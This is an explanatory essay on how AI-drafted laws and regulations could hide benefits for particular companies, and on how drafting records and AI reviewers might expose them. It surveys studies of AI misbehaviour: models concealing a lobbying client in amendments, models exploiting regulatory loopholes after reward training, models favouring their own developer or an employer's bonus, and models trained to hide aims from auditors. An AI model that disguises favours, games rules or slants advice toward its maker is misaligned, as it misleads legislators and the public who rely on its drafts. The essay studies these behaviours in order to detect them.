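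American registers include less about wording. Every quarter, federal lobbyists report their clients, income and the issues or bills they worked on, but they don't have to file the text they proposed. State rules vary. When *How AI Could Write Our Laws* appeared in 2023, North Dakota required lobbying reports only once a year, by which time a bill might already be law. Nine states at the time didn't require lobbyists to disclose their pay. The essay proposes that lobbyists publish a short summary of their demands within a few days of each meeting. A reader could then compare the demands with a clause's effect, even if AI had reworded the clause.

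### What an AI drafting record would contain

None of these rules would show how an AI system came to write a clause. A record that did would need five parts:

- the model and its exact version, with its settings and standing instructions
- every instruction that a user gave it
- the documents that users supplied or that the system looked up
- each successive draft, with its date and time
- the changes that people made by hand, with their names

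Published guidance recommends much less. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) quotes advice from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, to "label AI-assisted documents, specifying the tool and version used". That covers most of the first part and none of the others. For example, the label would not show whether the model had worked from a lobbyist's letter.

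Even this modest advice seems to have had little effect. Suvanto and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written text and ran it on written statements in the UK Parliament and motions in the Swedish one. It flagged 2.1% of the British texts from early 2026 and 6.5% of the Swedish ones from the 2025–26 session, compared with almost none from before ChatGPT's release. When run on individual paragraphs, it flagged at least one in 15% of the British texts and 9% of the Swedish ones, though with more false alarms. The researchers searched the texts for any mention of AI assistance and found none, but the politicians broke no rule because the guidance isn't binding.

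Detecting AI text is a poor substitute for a record of who proposed a provision. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that the style of congressional press releases changed in 2025, as AI writing tools spread, but the marker it used can't identify who wrote any particular release. Even a perfect detector would show only that a machine had chosen the words, not whose idea they expressed.

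### Finding the first draft with the date

Suppose the ministry had kept a full record for the water levy. A reviewer suspicious of the Eskhall exemption could search for the first draft containing "1 July 1962" and look at what had happened just before.

If an official's instruction contained the date, the exemption is an instructed benefit, and the record identifies the official. It may not identify the lobbyist who sent the official the idea, but the reviewer now knows whom to ask. If the date came from an old act the official supplied, the benefit is inherited. The record then shows that the official didn't invent it, and the reviewer can use the usual source-tracing methods on the history of the old act.

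An official with something to hide could write the clause in a private chatbot and paste it into the draft. The ministry's record wouldn't contain the private conversation, but it would show who pasted the text and when. That wouldn't amount to a confession, but it is more evidence than Barlett and Steele ever had for Bizcap's clause.

A record is least useful when the model itself introduced the benefit. It can show that nobody typed the date and no supplied document contained it, but not why the model added it. The reviewer could give the model the same instructions repeatedly. If it adds such a clause in 3% of attempts, 100 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one. This requires the original version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn. If hidden instructions caused the addition, only the developer could supply them.

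### Secrecy and 12,000 exchanges

Officials would have reasons to resist keeping such a record or handing it over. They need room to consider bad ideas in private, and what they type may include legal advice or a company's trade secrets. Sealing the record would deal with part of this problem. The ministry could keep the file closed and publish its digital fingerprint, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the contents. An auditor would open the file only when somebody challenged a clause. But an auditor who works for the same government may not deter officials much.

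Legislators have a stronger claim to secrecy. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from outside questioning about their legislative acts, and the Supreme Court has extended much of that protection to their aides. A court might therefore be unable to make a senator hand over a drafting record. Either chamber could still require one under its own rules, as both did for earmarks in 2007, but members would be enforcing those rules on themselves.

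The volume of records is a weaker objection. If five drafters each sent a model 40 instructions a day for 60 working days, they would leave 12,000 exchanges, and reading them all at two minutes each would take 400 hours. Tracing one clause would take far less time, because a computer can find the first draft that contains it. Publishing everything would give most readers more than they could get through, but keeping only the substantive changes would reopen the argument American agencies have had for decades about which changes count as substantive. An official who thought that changing 1952 to 1962 was a minor correction would leave out the one entry that explained Eskhall's exemption.

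## Experiments with language models as drafters and reviewers

Someone has to suspect a clause before anyone can trace it through a drafting record. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether language models can identify who benefits from a legal text, and whether they favor a company without being asked to.

A lobbyist first has to identify which bills matter to a client. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to judge whether a bill in Congress might be relevant to a company, given the bill's title, summary and subjects and the company's description of its own business. The model was right for 75.1% of 485 bill-company pairs, compared with 52.2% for the preceding model, text-davinci-002.

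That jump was less useful than it looks, because most of the pairs were irrelevant and a program that always answered "no" would have scored 70.9%. The newer model got about 20 more pairs right than such a program, and the older one got about 90 fewer. Nay also had the newer model write letters to the bills' sponsors on the companies' behalf. Its first letter for the drug company Alkermes supported a bill on drug prices but included no request that particularly suited Alkermes, and Nay had to state the company's interests explicitly to get a better one. Both models are long obsolete, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

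### 4,439 attempts to hide a client

Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2024), in *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents*, took the idea further in the experiment, mentioned earlier, where a model played a corporate lobbyist. Their data set, LobbyLens, combines bills in Congress with the companies that Nay had used. The experiment worked like this:

1. The researchers started with 10,602 bills that had short summaries, and 121 public companies. Software scored how well each company's business matched each bill. They kept the companies that scored within 3% of the best match and dropped any bill with fewer than four of them. That left 936 bills with 4 to 12 companies each, or 4,439 bill-company pairs.
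2. For each pair, one model proposed amendments to the bill that would favour the company without naming it.
3. A second model, the reviewer, read the amendments, a summary of the bill and descriptions of all the companies matched to it. It took the companies two at a time and chose the one that would benefit more. A formula turned these choices into a ranking.
4. The reviewer succeeded if it ranked the true client first.

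A reviewer that guessed at random would still succeed sometimes. For a bill with *n* companies it would be right once in *n* trials, and each such bill provides exactly *n* trials, one for each company as the client. So guessing gives an average of one success per bill, whatever *n* is:

$$\text{chance rate} = \frac{936}{4439} \approx 21\%$$

The table shows how often reviewers identified the client from a first draft. In one column the reviewer is a copy of the drafting model, and in the other it is always Qwen 72B, the largest of the six. The numbers in the models' names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

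| Drafting model | Developer | Found by a copy of itself | Found by Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mistral | 43.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 7B | Alibaba | 44.9% | 85.8% |
| Mixtral 47B | Mistral | 45.4% | 55.4% |
| Yi 34B | 01.AI | 55.6% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 14B | Alibaba | 61.1% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 72B | Alibaba | 83.6% | 83.6% |

Even the weakest reviewer did twice as well as chance. Larger reviewers generally did better, most clearly among the Qwen models. However, Mixtral did little better than the much smaller Mistral 7B. Detection fell by 13.8 to 42.4 percentage points over repeated attempts.

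Some of the misses had little to do with concealment. When Qwen 14B drafted amendments without instructions to hide the benefit, the reviewer still failed to name the client in about 22% of trials. An amendment written for one company may help another more, in which case a reviewer that correctly ranks the companies by benefit will name the wrong client.

On a tenth of the data, Qwen 14B identified 62.1% of clients when given descriptions of the companies, but only 49.5% when given just their names. With names alone, it probably relied on what it had learnt about the companies in training, since all of them were public and many were well known. The training data would have contained much less about a private firm such as Bizcap.

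The researchers also had ten people check 100 samples from Qwen 72B. The ten judged that the first amendments would produce the intended benefit in 90.4% of cases, close to the automatic check's 91.0%. They considered 82.6% of the benefits substantial and 97% of the reviewer's explanations appropriate. This is good evidence that the amendments contained real benefits and that the reviewer's correct answers weren't lucky guesses.

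### A short list with the answer on it

The reviewers had a much easier job than a legislature's staff would, because they chose from at most 12 companies and the client was always among them. Six million firms form about 18 trillion pairs, so a real reviewer would need a way to draw up a shortlist without comparing every pair.

Every set of amendments also had a hidden client, so the experiment can't show how often a reviewer would accuse an innocent sponsor. That rate matters because false accusations can easily outnumber correct ones when favours are rare. The bills were short, with summaries of at most about 600 tokens (words or parts of words), so the experiment didn't test whether a reviewer could find a favour in a long tax bill.

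The favours were also unlike most of those in the 1986 Act. One amendment, written for a food retailer with many local suppliers, encouraged schools to buy local produce. It would have helped any company with such suppliers, and it had no dates or thresholds to exclude the retailer's competitors. So the experiment mostly tested whether a reviewer could connect a policy with a line of business, as someone would have needed to do with Microsoft and the Massachusetts schools bill. It provides little evidence about closed classes, for which counting beneficiaries works better.

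All six models are now old. A current model would probably be a better reviewer, but it would also be a better lobbyist, and the experiment can't show which improvement would matter more.

### Loopholes in real tax law

More recent work has used real laws. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) collects 36 schemes for avoiding American taxes, mostly from a public list of transactions that the tax authorities consider abusive. Two of the schemes exploited flaws in the wording of the 2017 tax law. A tax specialist spent at least nine hours writing up each scheme with the legal texts it relied on.

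OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 34 or 35 of the 36 schemes to be at least legally arguable. The researchers then changed one step in each scheme so that the scheme could no longer work. A specialist would have rejected all 36 altered schemes, but the models still called between 12 and 20 of them arguable.

This readiness to agree is a problem for anyone who uses a model to look for favours. The model may answer yes when asked whether an odd date in a clause could serve a public purpose, and yes again when asked whether the date could be a favour to one company. Asking both questions would at least reveal the inconsistency.

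Two older models also tried to invent schemes from the same laws and facts. The specialist judged that 11 of the 36 schemes from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, as would seven from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of o1-preview's schemes appears to have been new. When o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the schemes, their grades correlated with the specialist's at only 0.30 to 0.48, where 1 would mean the same ranking. These models could sometimes find a loophole, but they weren't good at judging whether a loophole was real.

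Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, reconstructed 32 real sets of rules as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, by rewarding it for plans that achieved good results under the rules, without mentioning loopholes. The plans exploited 61% of the weaknesses that later amendments had fixed. Before this training, the model found 54% in the same number of tries, so it already had most of the ability. It may have read about some of these loopholes, which were public, but after training it also found 52% of the loopholes in 20 sets of rules that the researchers had made up.

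The model was much worse at reviewing its own plans, and recognised only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. It did best when a plan raised an obvious legal or ethical problem, but often missed weaknesses that came from unclear procedures or from several rules acting together. It would probably also struggle to spot a favour like the food-plant exemption, in which every condition looks reasonable alone.

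Another approach is to translate the law into formal rules and analyze them with ordinary software. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o detected a known inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three prompting methods. It recommends using models for the translation and rule-based software for the check. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that found a loophole by simulating what taxpayers could do under formal rules. The main obstacle was that even larger models did not translate the law well enough. An automated beneficiary count divides the work in the same way, since a model can write the query and a database can run it.

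Vague wording is easier for a model to find, though not necessarily to classify. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) used Llama 3.3 to look for ambiguities in the 20 laws that the Greek parliament discussed most in 2025. The model flagged 312, compared with 214 for a simple search for stock phrases. About a quarter of the 312 left important details to a later ministerial decision, which is one way to disguise a benefit. But no legal expert had checked the results, and the researchers expect the model to misclassify some transitional provisions as contradictions, because a delayed start looks like an exception to the main rule. Such errors would matter when looking for hidden benefits, since many of the 1986 favours were in transition rules.

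### Who would gain from this policy?

None of these loophole studies asked a model to name a law's beneficiaries. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) came closer by giving models the text of an AI policy and information from before its adoption. It then asked them to predict which of 12 broad groups, such as model developers and suppliers of computing power, the policy would affect, and whether each group would gain or lose.

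A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did best after the researchers trained it on earlier cases. It scored 0.62 out of 1 at identifying the affected groups and 0.85 at telling gains from losses. Larger models without this training scored at least 0.18 lower on the first task and 0.17 lower on the second. Identifying the affected groups was harder, and LobbyLens had largely done this for its reviewers by giving them a short list.

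People don't fully agree on such questions either. Two annotators labelled the same 90 pairs of organisations and policies as benefit, harm, neutral or uncertain, and gave the same label to 72% of them. When both chose either benefit or harm, they agreed 95% of the time. So some of the models' errors may reflect real doubt about whether a policy affects an organisation at all.

The models that Le and colleagues tested were already old in 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. Neither their experiment nor LobbyLens tested whether a model, given a full bill and a company register, could identify the firm a clause was written for.

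### When the model's maker has a stake

A model-originated benefit requires no instruction from the user. Most of the evidence on it comes from experiments in which models give advice. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) changed one detail in a question and measured how the models' answers changed. In one test, a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years and mentioned a possible investment in one of six AI companies. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google.

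Another test used a request closer to one an official might make. The user had an interesting job at one company and an offer of a better-paid but duller job at another, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's replies cited a paper arguing that employees can reshape dull jobs, compared with 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper were also more favourable to moving when Anthropic had made the offer.

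A ministry that asks a model for background on a proposed exemption could get the same kind of slant. Every paper on the list might be real and every summary defensible, but the selection could still be biased. A reader would rarely be warned, since most of the models mentioned a possible bias in less than 1% of their answers. The exception was Fable 5, which mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of replies when Anthropic had made the offer.

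Betley and colleagues caution that the biases were often small. They also developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results aren't a fair ranking of companies.

Other experiments confirm that models sometimes favour their makers. For *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to recommend brands in 42 categories. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their recommendations for an AI assistant, compared with 15% for other companies' models. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

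The preference can also follow an identity that someone assigns to the model. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o gave an average rating of 5.17 to a job candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was Gemini Flash, it rated the candidate who praised Gemini slightly higher, at 5.12 compared with 5.05. Across all variants, models favoured the candidate or software that matched their supposed identity in 20 of 24 tests. So a vendor that sells a drafting assistant under its own name might unintentionally lead the underlying model to favour that vendor.

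A model may also favour whoever it works for. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes a company whose projected income was $30,000 below the target its chief executive needed to meet for a $250,000 bonus. In one trial, the model noted in its reasoning that ending a research programme would save $75,000 and secure the bonus, and also that the assessment "must be objective". Models could mention such a bonus openly and still treat it as a business reason instead of an interest to set aside. In a ministry, the equivalent would be a draft that benefits the minister's constituency and openly lists this as an advantage.

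Outside text can also change a model's recommendation. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models tended to favour established brands, but that authoritative-sounding claims, including invented clinical evidence, reliably reversed this in direct comparisons. A lobbyist's paper among a drafting model's sources might have a similar effect, and the result would then be an inherited benefit. Sponsor bias may be easier to remove. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a user's request of about thirty tokens eliminated the effect of sponsorship in all twelve models tested, though the paper identifies harmful sponsored products as an exception that matters for policy.

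None of these experiments had a model draft a law that affected its own maker. Researchers could test whether a model favors its maker by adapting Betley and colleagues' method. They could give the model a table of six AI companies with invented figures for computing power, ask it to draft a threshold for a new safety rule, then swap the companies' names and repeat. Suppose a company with the same figures escaped the rule in 30% of drafts under another name and in 36% under the name of the model's maker. About 960 drafts under each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

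### Auditing a model for a planted aim

Someone could also deliberately train a model to serve a hidden interest. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for practice in finding such aims. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation, and the researchers trained it not to disclose that behaviour. An auditing system based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

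When the auditor could only chat with the suspect model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many different passages for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, the auditor succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs on models that had learnt their behaviour from documents describing it. The overall rate of 58.0% implies a success rate of only about 31% on models that had learnt it from example conversations. A government auditor usually wouldn't know which training method a culprit had used.

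All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the experiment, like LobbyLens, couldn't measure false accusations. The auditor could also experiment freely with the model. A legislature that uses a commercial drafting service might not have that much access to the model, especially to its hidden instructions.

An auditor can instead look for hidden aims in what a model writes. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) had small models produce ten kinds of manipulative reply, such as undisclosed promotion of a product, and tested detectors on these replies. Trained classifiers did badly when a familiar kind of manipulation appeared in a new context, and they often flagged innocent replies that used similar words. The researchers also tried language models as judges. Methods that did well under controlled conditions failed when the type of manipulation was unknown, and neither larger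 models nor reasoning models solved the problem.

The manipulation in these tests was deliberately obvious, and a single date in a long clause would be subtler. The result suggests that a reviewer should ask a model specific questions, such as which companies a date excludes, instead of whether anything in the bill looks suspicious. Srivastav and colleagues also found that even a modest rate of false alarms makes a detector impractical when the problem is rare.

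Pradhan and colleagues found that models able to argue either side of a question may still slant their advice. A debate exercise would therefore be a poor audit, since a model could pass it and still slant an official's briefing.

### Would a person notice?

The people who checked the LobbyLens samples already knew which company each amendment was meant to help, so they only had to confirm the benefit. Even so, when two of them judged the same samples, they agreed only 75.3% of the time. Someone who had to find the company without help would presumably do worse, but the experiment didn't test that.

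People who write with a slanted assistant may be especially poor at noticing the slant. Srivastav and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and others in which a writing assistant that favoured one point of view changed both what people wrote and their attitudes afterwards. An official whose opinion had shifted in this way would have less reason to question the draft. But a shift in opinion is different from missing a hidden beneficiary, and neither this result nor the LobbyLens check shows how often legislative staff would notice a hidden benefit in an AI-written clause.

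*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which tested models on the explanatory statements that accompany Romanian bills, argues that an invented fact is more likely to get past a reviewer who doesn't know the subject and to influence a legislator who has no time to check it. The same would be true of an invented justification for a disguised benefit.

### One reviewer or several

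If one model misses a favour, a model from another developer might find it. This should work well against bias towards a particular company. In the question about the AI bubble, Claude models leaned towards Anthropic and OpenAI's models didn't, so a panel containing both would be more likely to catch a clause that helped Anthropic.

Using several reviewers would work less well against blind spots that models share. If each of three reviewers misses 20% of favours and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same favour only 0.8% of the time. But if 10% of favours are of a kind that no current model notices, and each reviewer's other misses are unrelated, all three will miss about 10.1%, and adding more current models won't bring that below 10%. More reviewers would also raise more false alarms if a single flag were enough to start an investigation.

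Models from different developers do share some tendencies. Parikh found that they often recommended a different brand from the one they named first, and that different models tended to switch to the same alternative. When simply asked to name a running shoe, they usually named Nike, but they recommended Brooks. This kind of shift occurred in 26 of the 42 categories and in models from every major developer.

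Parikh looked for the cause in open models whose developers had published each stage of training. The biggest shift came when the models were trained on which of two answers was better. Of the 260,000 pairs of answers used to train one model, only three had a better answer that named the brand models now recommend, so the shared preference must have come from something less direct. Parikh suspects the judge models, which developers use to decide which answers are better. GPT-4o had rated the training answers for an open model called Tulu 3, and this stage of training moved Tulu's choices about 8 percentage points towards the brands GPT-4o favoured.

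Similar judges could also give reviewers from different developers the same idea of good legal analysis. That would add to the risk that models trained on similar text all question exact dates but pass round numbers. Parikh tested brands and everyday choices, such as naming or choosing a sauce, not legal clauses, so the study offers a plausible explanation of how shared blind spots could arise but doesn't measure them.

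The LobbyLens results complicate the case for choosing a reviewer from a different developer. Qwen 72B identified the client in 75% to 86% of first drafts by Qwen models, but in only 49% to 55% of those by Mistral, Mixtral and Yi. An automatic check, which also used Qwen 72B, found the intended benefit about as often in the other developers' drafts as in those by Qwen 7B. Perhaps a model interprets text from a closely related model more accurately. If that is also true of current models, a good review panel would include a model related to the drafter as well as models from other developers. However, the evidence comes from one large reviewer, and the other developers' models may have been better at concealment.

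Having several models discuss a bill may add little. Le and colleagues compared one model that considered all the affected groups against separate copies that each considered only one. The separate copies did worse, and letting them read each other's answers and revise their own barely changed the scores. Each copy had a different task, so several full reviews of the same clause might still help. But the result suggests that each reviewer should consider all the affected groups.

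A legislature could hide the name of the drafting system from reviewers, and probably should. Betley and colleagues had coding agents choose the best of four answers, all written by one model but randomly labelled as the work of different models. The agents preferred answers labelled with the names of more capable models, and sometimes those labelled with a model from their own developer. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed the bias. Reviewers should still see the names and descriptions of the companies a clause might help, because LobbyLens reviewers did much worse without that information.

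A legislature could measure how independent its reviewers are by testing them on clauses with planted favours. Suppose two models each miss 20 out of 100 favours. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss about four, so adding the second model finds about 16 more. If they both miss the same 15, adding it finds only five more.

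## AI drafting in legislatures and agencies

In the US House of Representatives, the nonpartisan lawyers of the Office of the Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into statutory language, and they are still the people who read draft bills most closely. In August 2026, Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were drafting bills with Claude and ChatGPT, and that the office was struggling to keep up.

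The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* reports that Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who had worked in or with the office. One anonymous adviser's impression was that the lawyers spend "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than they would need to write it from scratch. Warren Burke, who heads the office, had told Congress in March that "we are bracing for AI to expand our workload", and that text from outsiders, whether written by a person or a computer, often takes much longer to review.

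Wade Ballou, Burke's predecessor, told Politico that AI struggles to tell whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Another source described AI-drafted bills that define a "state" as one of the 50 states, which can exclude Washington, D.C., and tribal nations from a programme. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* treats such errors as a workflow problem, which is probably right. A model is likely to miss these choices if its answer goes straight into a bill, and likely to do better if someone questions the answer and supplies the existing law.

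A draft can also skip legal review. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, announced a "formatting only" track for clients who already have text and don't want the lawyers' advice. This gives the lawyers more time for clients who do want advice, but it also means that a clause written by a lobbyist or a chatbot can look much like one the office wrote.

### 72% or 5.7%

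Politico cited a 72% rise in requests to the office. That figure, from Burke's 2025 testimony, covers only the first 60 days of the Congress that began that January. The rise over the first 13 months was 5.7%, according to Burke's 2026 testimony.

| Period | Requests, previous Congress | Requests, current Congress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| Rest of the first 13 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |
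| First 13 months | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |

If the office counted requests the same way both times, the whole increase came in the first 60 days, and after that members made fewer requests than they had two years earlier. This doesn't look like a steady increase in AI text. AI could still have added to the workload if the drafts members sent in took longer to fix.

The office grew from 47 attorneys in 2018, with an average of 15.5 years' experience, to 68 in 2024, with an average of 11.4. New recruits lower the average without taking knowledge away, so total experience is a fairer measure. It rose by 6%, from about 730 years to about 775, while the number of bills introduced in each two-year Congress rose by 43%. The most experienced lawyers are also leaving. About nine had served 30 years or more in 2018, but only about seven had by April 2025. According to the 2026 testimony, 58% of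 the office's 78 attorneys had served less than ten years.

In 2023 and 2024 the office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments. With 68 attorneys, that is about three drafts per attorney every two working days. Many drafts are short, but a lawyer working at that pace has little time to look up which companies a date in a draft fits.

### "Claude responded"

The defence bill is a good place to hide a favour because Congress passes one every year and few people read all the amendments. Burke testified in 2025 that one recent version drew 1,387 amendments. The House accepted 338 of them, and the bill grew from 1,008 pages to 1,484. One person spending three hours on each amendment would need about two years of full-time work to check them all.

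In June 2026 Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, drew criticism over her summary of an amendment to a bill. A member of her staff had pasted in a chatbot's answer, including a timestamp and the words "Claude responded". Luna said that most staff use AI, but that she hadn't used it to write the amendment itself. People noticed only because the staff member had been careless. A busy member may read only the summary, so a fluent summary that left out a narrow exception would do more harm than a garbled one.

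Luna's office hadn't broken any House rule. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post investigation, describes internal House guidance that bars staff from putting constituents' information into a chatbot, generating deepfakes, using AI to make personnel decisions or having it finalize legislation. AI may therefore help write a bill as long as a person finalizes it, and a staff member could claim to have done that after reading a clause once and making a trivial edit.

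In theory, staff who break the rules can be fired or imprisoned. The Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staff, and nobody it asked knew of any formal discipline. Most staff said they didn't know the rules, and catching violations depends largely on people reporting a colleague or themselves. The two chambers also approve different tools. AEI's *Can Congress Use AI* reports that the House allows Claude but the Senate doesn't, and that neither chamber has provided much training.

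One Republican aide told the Post that he uses Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to spending bills, the kind of bill that carried the clause for Seattle's baseball buses. The Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, has built its own drafting tool, the "Byrd Bot", which generates text that complies with the Senate's Byrd rule. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that the group used the tool for a proposal to cut spending and taxes by $1.6 trillion. The Byrd rule has already given human drafters a reason to describe recipients in general terms. A model that keeps rewriting a clause until it complies could disguise a recipient even if nobody meant to.

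Some confidentiality rules would prevent useful checks as well as leaks. *Unleashing Efficiency*, by the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation, quotes earlier House guidance telling offices not to share draft legislation with AI tools. *Generative AI Use Policy*, a template for congressional offices, also treats unpublished drafts as sensitive. An office that followed these rules couldn't ask a chatbot who would benefit from a clause until the bill was public.

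### What the Comparative Print Suite shows

House staff have one dependable tool for reading bills. The Comparative Print Suite shows how a bill would change existing law and how two versions of a bill differ. Since 1929, House committees have had to report how their bills would change the law, and experts used to spend weeks working through the amendments in a large bill. Mador-Haim and Hershowitz (2023), in *Executing United States Bills into Law*, describe how the software does this:

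1. It searches the bill for phrases such as "is amended".
2. It translates each amendment into commands such as "strike" and "insert", with an exact location.
3. It fetches the current text from a database of laws.
4. It carries out the commands and saves the new text, or reports an error.

The software follows a fixed grammar instead of predicting likely words, so it doesn't invent changes as a chatbot might. Of 194,151 amendments from the 2021–22 Congress, it parsed 94.5% and carried out 69%. Most of the amendments it parsed but couldn't carry out failed because the database lacked the law, or because the law's text didn't match the text the amendment referred to, which can reveal a drafting mistake.

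Suppose that the food-plant exemption had become law with a licence date of 1 July 1952, and that a later bill contained only this instruction:

> Section 12(a) is amended by striking "1952" and inserting "1962".

A reader of the bill alone would learn almost nothing. A tool like the Suite would show the whole exemption with the new date, so the reader would know that the change concerned food plants and the water levy. But it wouldn't show that no firm met all the conditions under the old date and that Eskhall Sugar, and perhaps Corrow Canning, would qualify under the new one. The reader would need the licence register and payroll records to learn that, because the Suite works only with the text of bills and laws.

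The Suite also can't show how a free-standing clause changes existing text, because the clause doesn't amend any existing text. Comparing versions of the bill would at least show that someone had added the clause since the last draft. That would help with late changes like the 383 pages that senators received one Saturday in December 2009.

The Office of the Clerk (2026) reported in July that all House staff can compare versions of a bill. More than 400 have taken the course that lets them see how a bill would change current law, and more than 70 staff in Senate offices have access through a pilot. The Library of Congress is also testing a program that finds bills with similar text. It could help trace a clause that came from another bill, but rewording could defeat it, as it defeats other text matchers.

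### "We want good enough"

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Transportation Department planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. The department had demonstrated the tool to more than 100 employees the month before. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. According to notes of a meeting, Gregory Zerzan, the department's top lawyer, said, "We want good enough." He wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

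At the demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. That text is the binding part of a rule and the most likely place for a disguised benefit. The presenter reportedly called most of the preamble "word salad". An agency gives its reasons in the preamble, and a reviewer can compare a clause's conditions with those reasons. But if a model wrote the reasons to fit an existing clause, the reviewer learns very little from a good match.

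ProPublica found one reported case, in which an employee who had attended a briefing said that the Department of Transportation had used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, but the rule was still unpublished. *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) changed the department's rulemaking procedures in April. Its summary mentions neither AI nor who benefits from rules.

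Legal risk was still a concern that summer. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported worries that AI would make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. In SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), former officials warned that courts might overturn rules associated with AI. These are predictions about future cases, and they concern how an agency reaches its decision. An agency could therefore explain itself well enough to win in court and still have favoured one company.

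Other agencies plan to use AI to remove rules. According to Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents to rescind them. The advocacy group Public Citizen describes a similar planned tool, SweetREX, which would leave human oversight to each agency's discretion.

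A repeal can also hide a special-interest benefit. Suppose a rule requires extra inspections of gas pipelines that are more than 60 years old and cross a river, and only one company still has such pipelines. Repealing the rule helps only that company, but the repeal contains no suspicious date or threshold. To find the beneficiary, a reviewer has to check who was subject to the old rule.

### Virginia and the Emirates

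In July 2025 Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a start-up founded that year, according to McQue in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* The software scans regulations and guidance for text that agencies could cut, and the goal was to reduce regulation by a third. Vulcan says its software can also propose new regulatory text, but McQue doesn't mention any Virginia rule that it drafted. Youngkin left office in January 2026, so his successor can decide whether to keep the order.

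McQue also reported that Vulcan said its customers included the US Education Department and a South Carolina political group that wants less regulation. Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, commented under the article that the company works with neither. Jones said nobody had contacted Vulcan, but according to the article, Vulcan didn't respond to requests for comment. Jones called the description "very inaccurate" but didn't specifically dispute the part about Virginia.

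The United Arab Emirates government presented a more ambitious plan in a white paper in January 2026. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* explains that a new Regulatory Intelligence Office is to bring all the country's laws, regulations and court decisions into one machine-readable system. AI would help draft laws within limits set by people, and people would review the drafts. The system would also monitor each law's effects in real time.

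The white paper proposes a system and does not examine laws that AI has already drafted. Its monitoring could help detect disguised benefits, but only if the government recorded and published who received each one. An exemption that saved a single company £5 million would then stand out within months. If the system tracked only total cost or economic growth, the same exemption could look like a success.

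### What human drafters have to check

Few of the rules for human drafters concern who benefits from a law. By law, the House's legislative counsel must stay impartial on policy and keep members' communications confidential, much as a private lawyer would. Burke describes the office's task as producing "clear, faithful, and coherent expressions of legislative policies". A lawyer who realised that a date in a bill fitted only one company could warn the member who had asked for it, but not the public. If the member wanted to favour that company, the lawyer would still have to draft the provision faithfully and well. Drafting manuals don't help much either, because they deal mainly with form, such as how to number paragraphs or word a definition.

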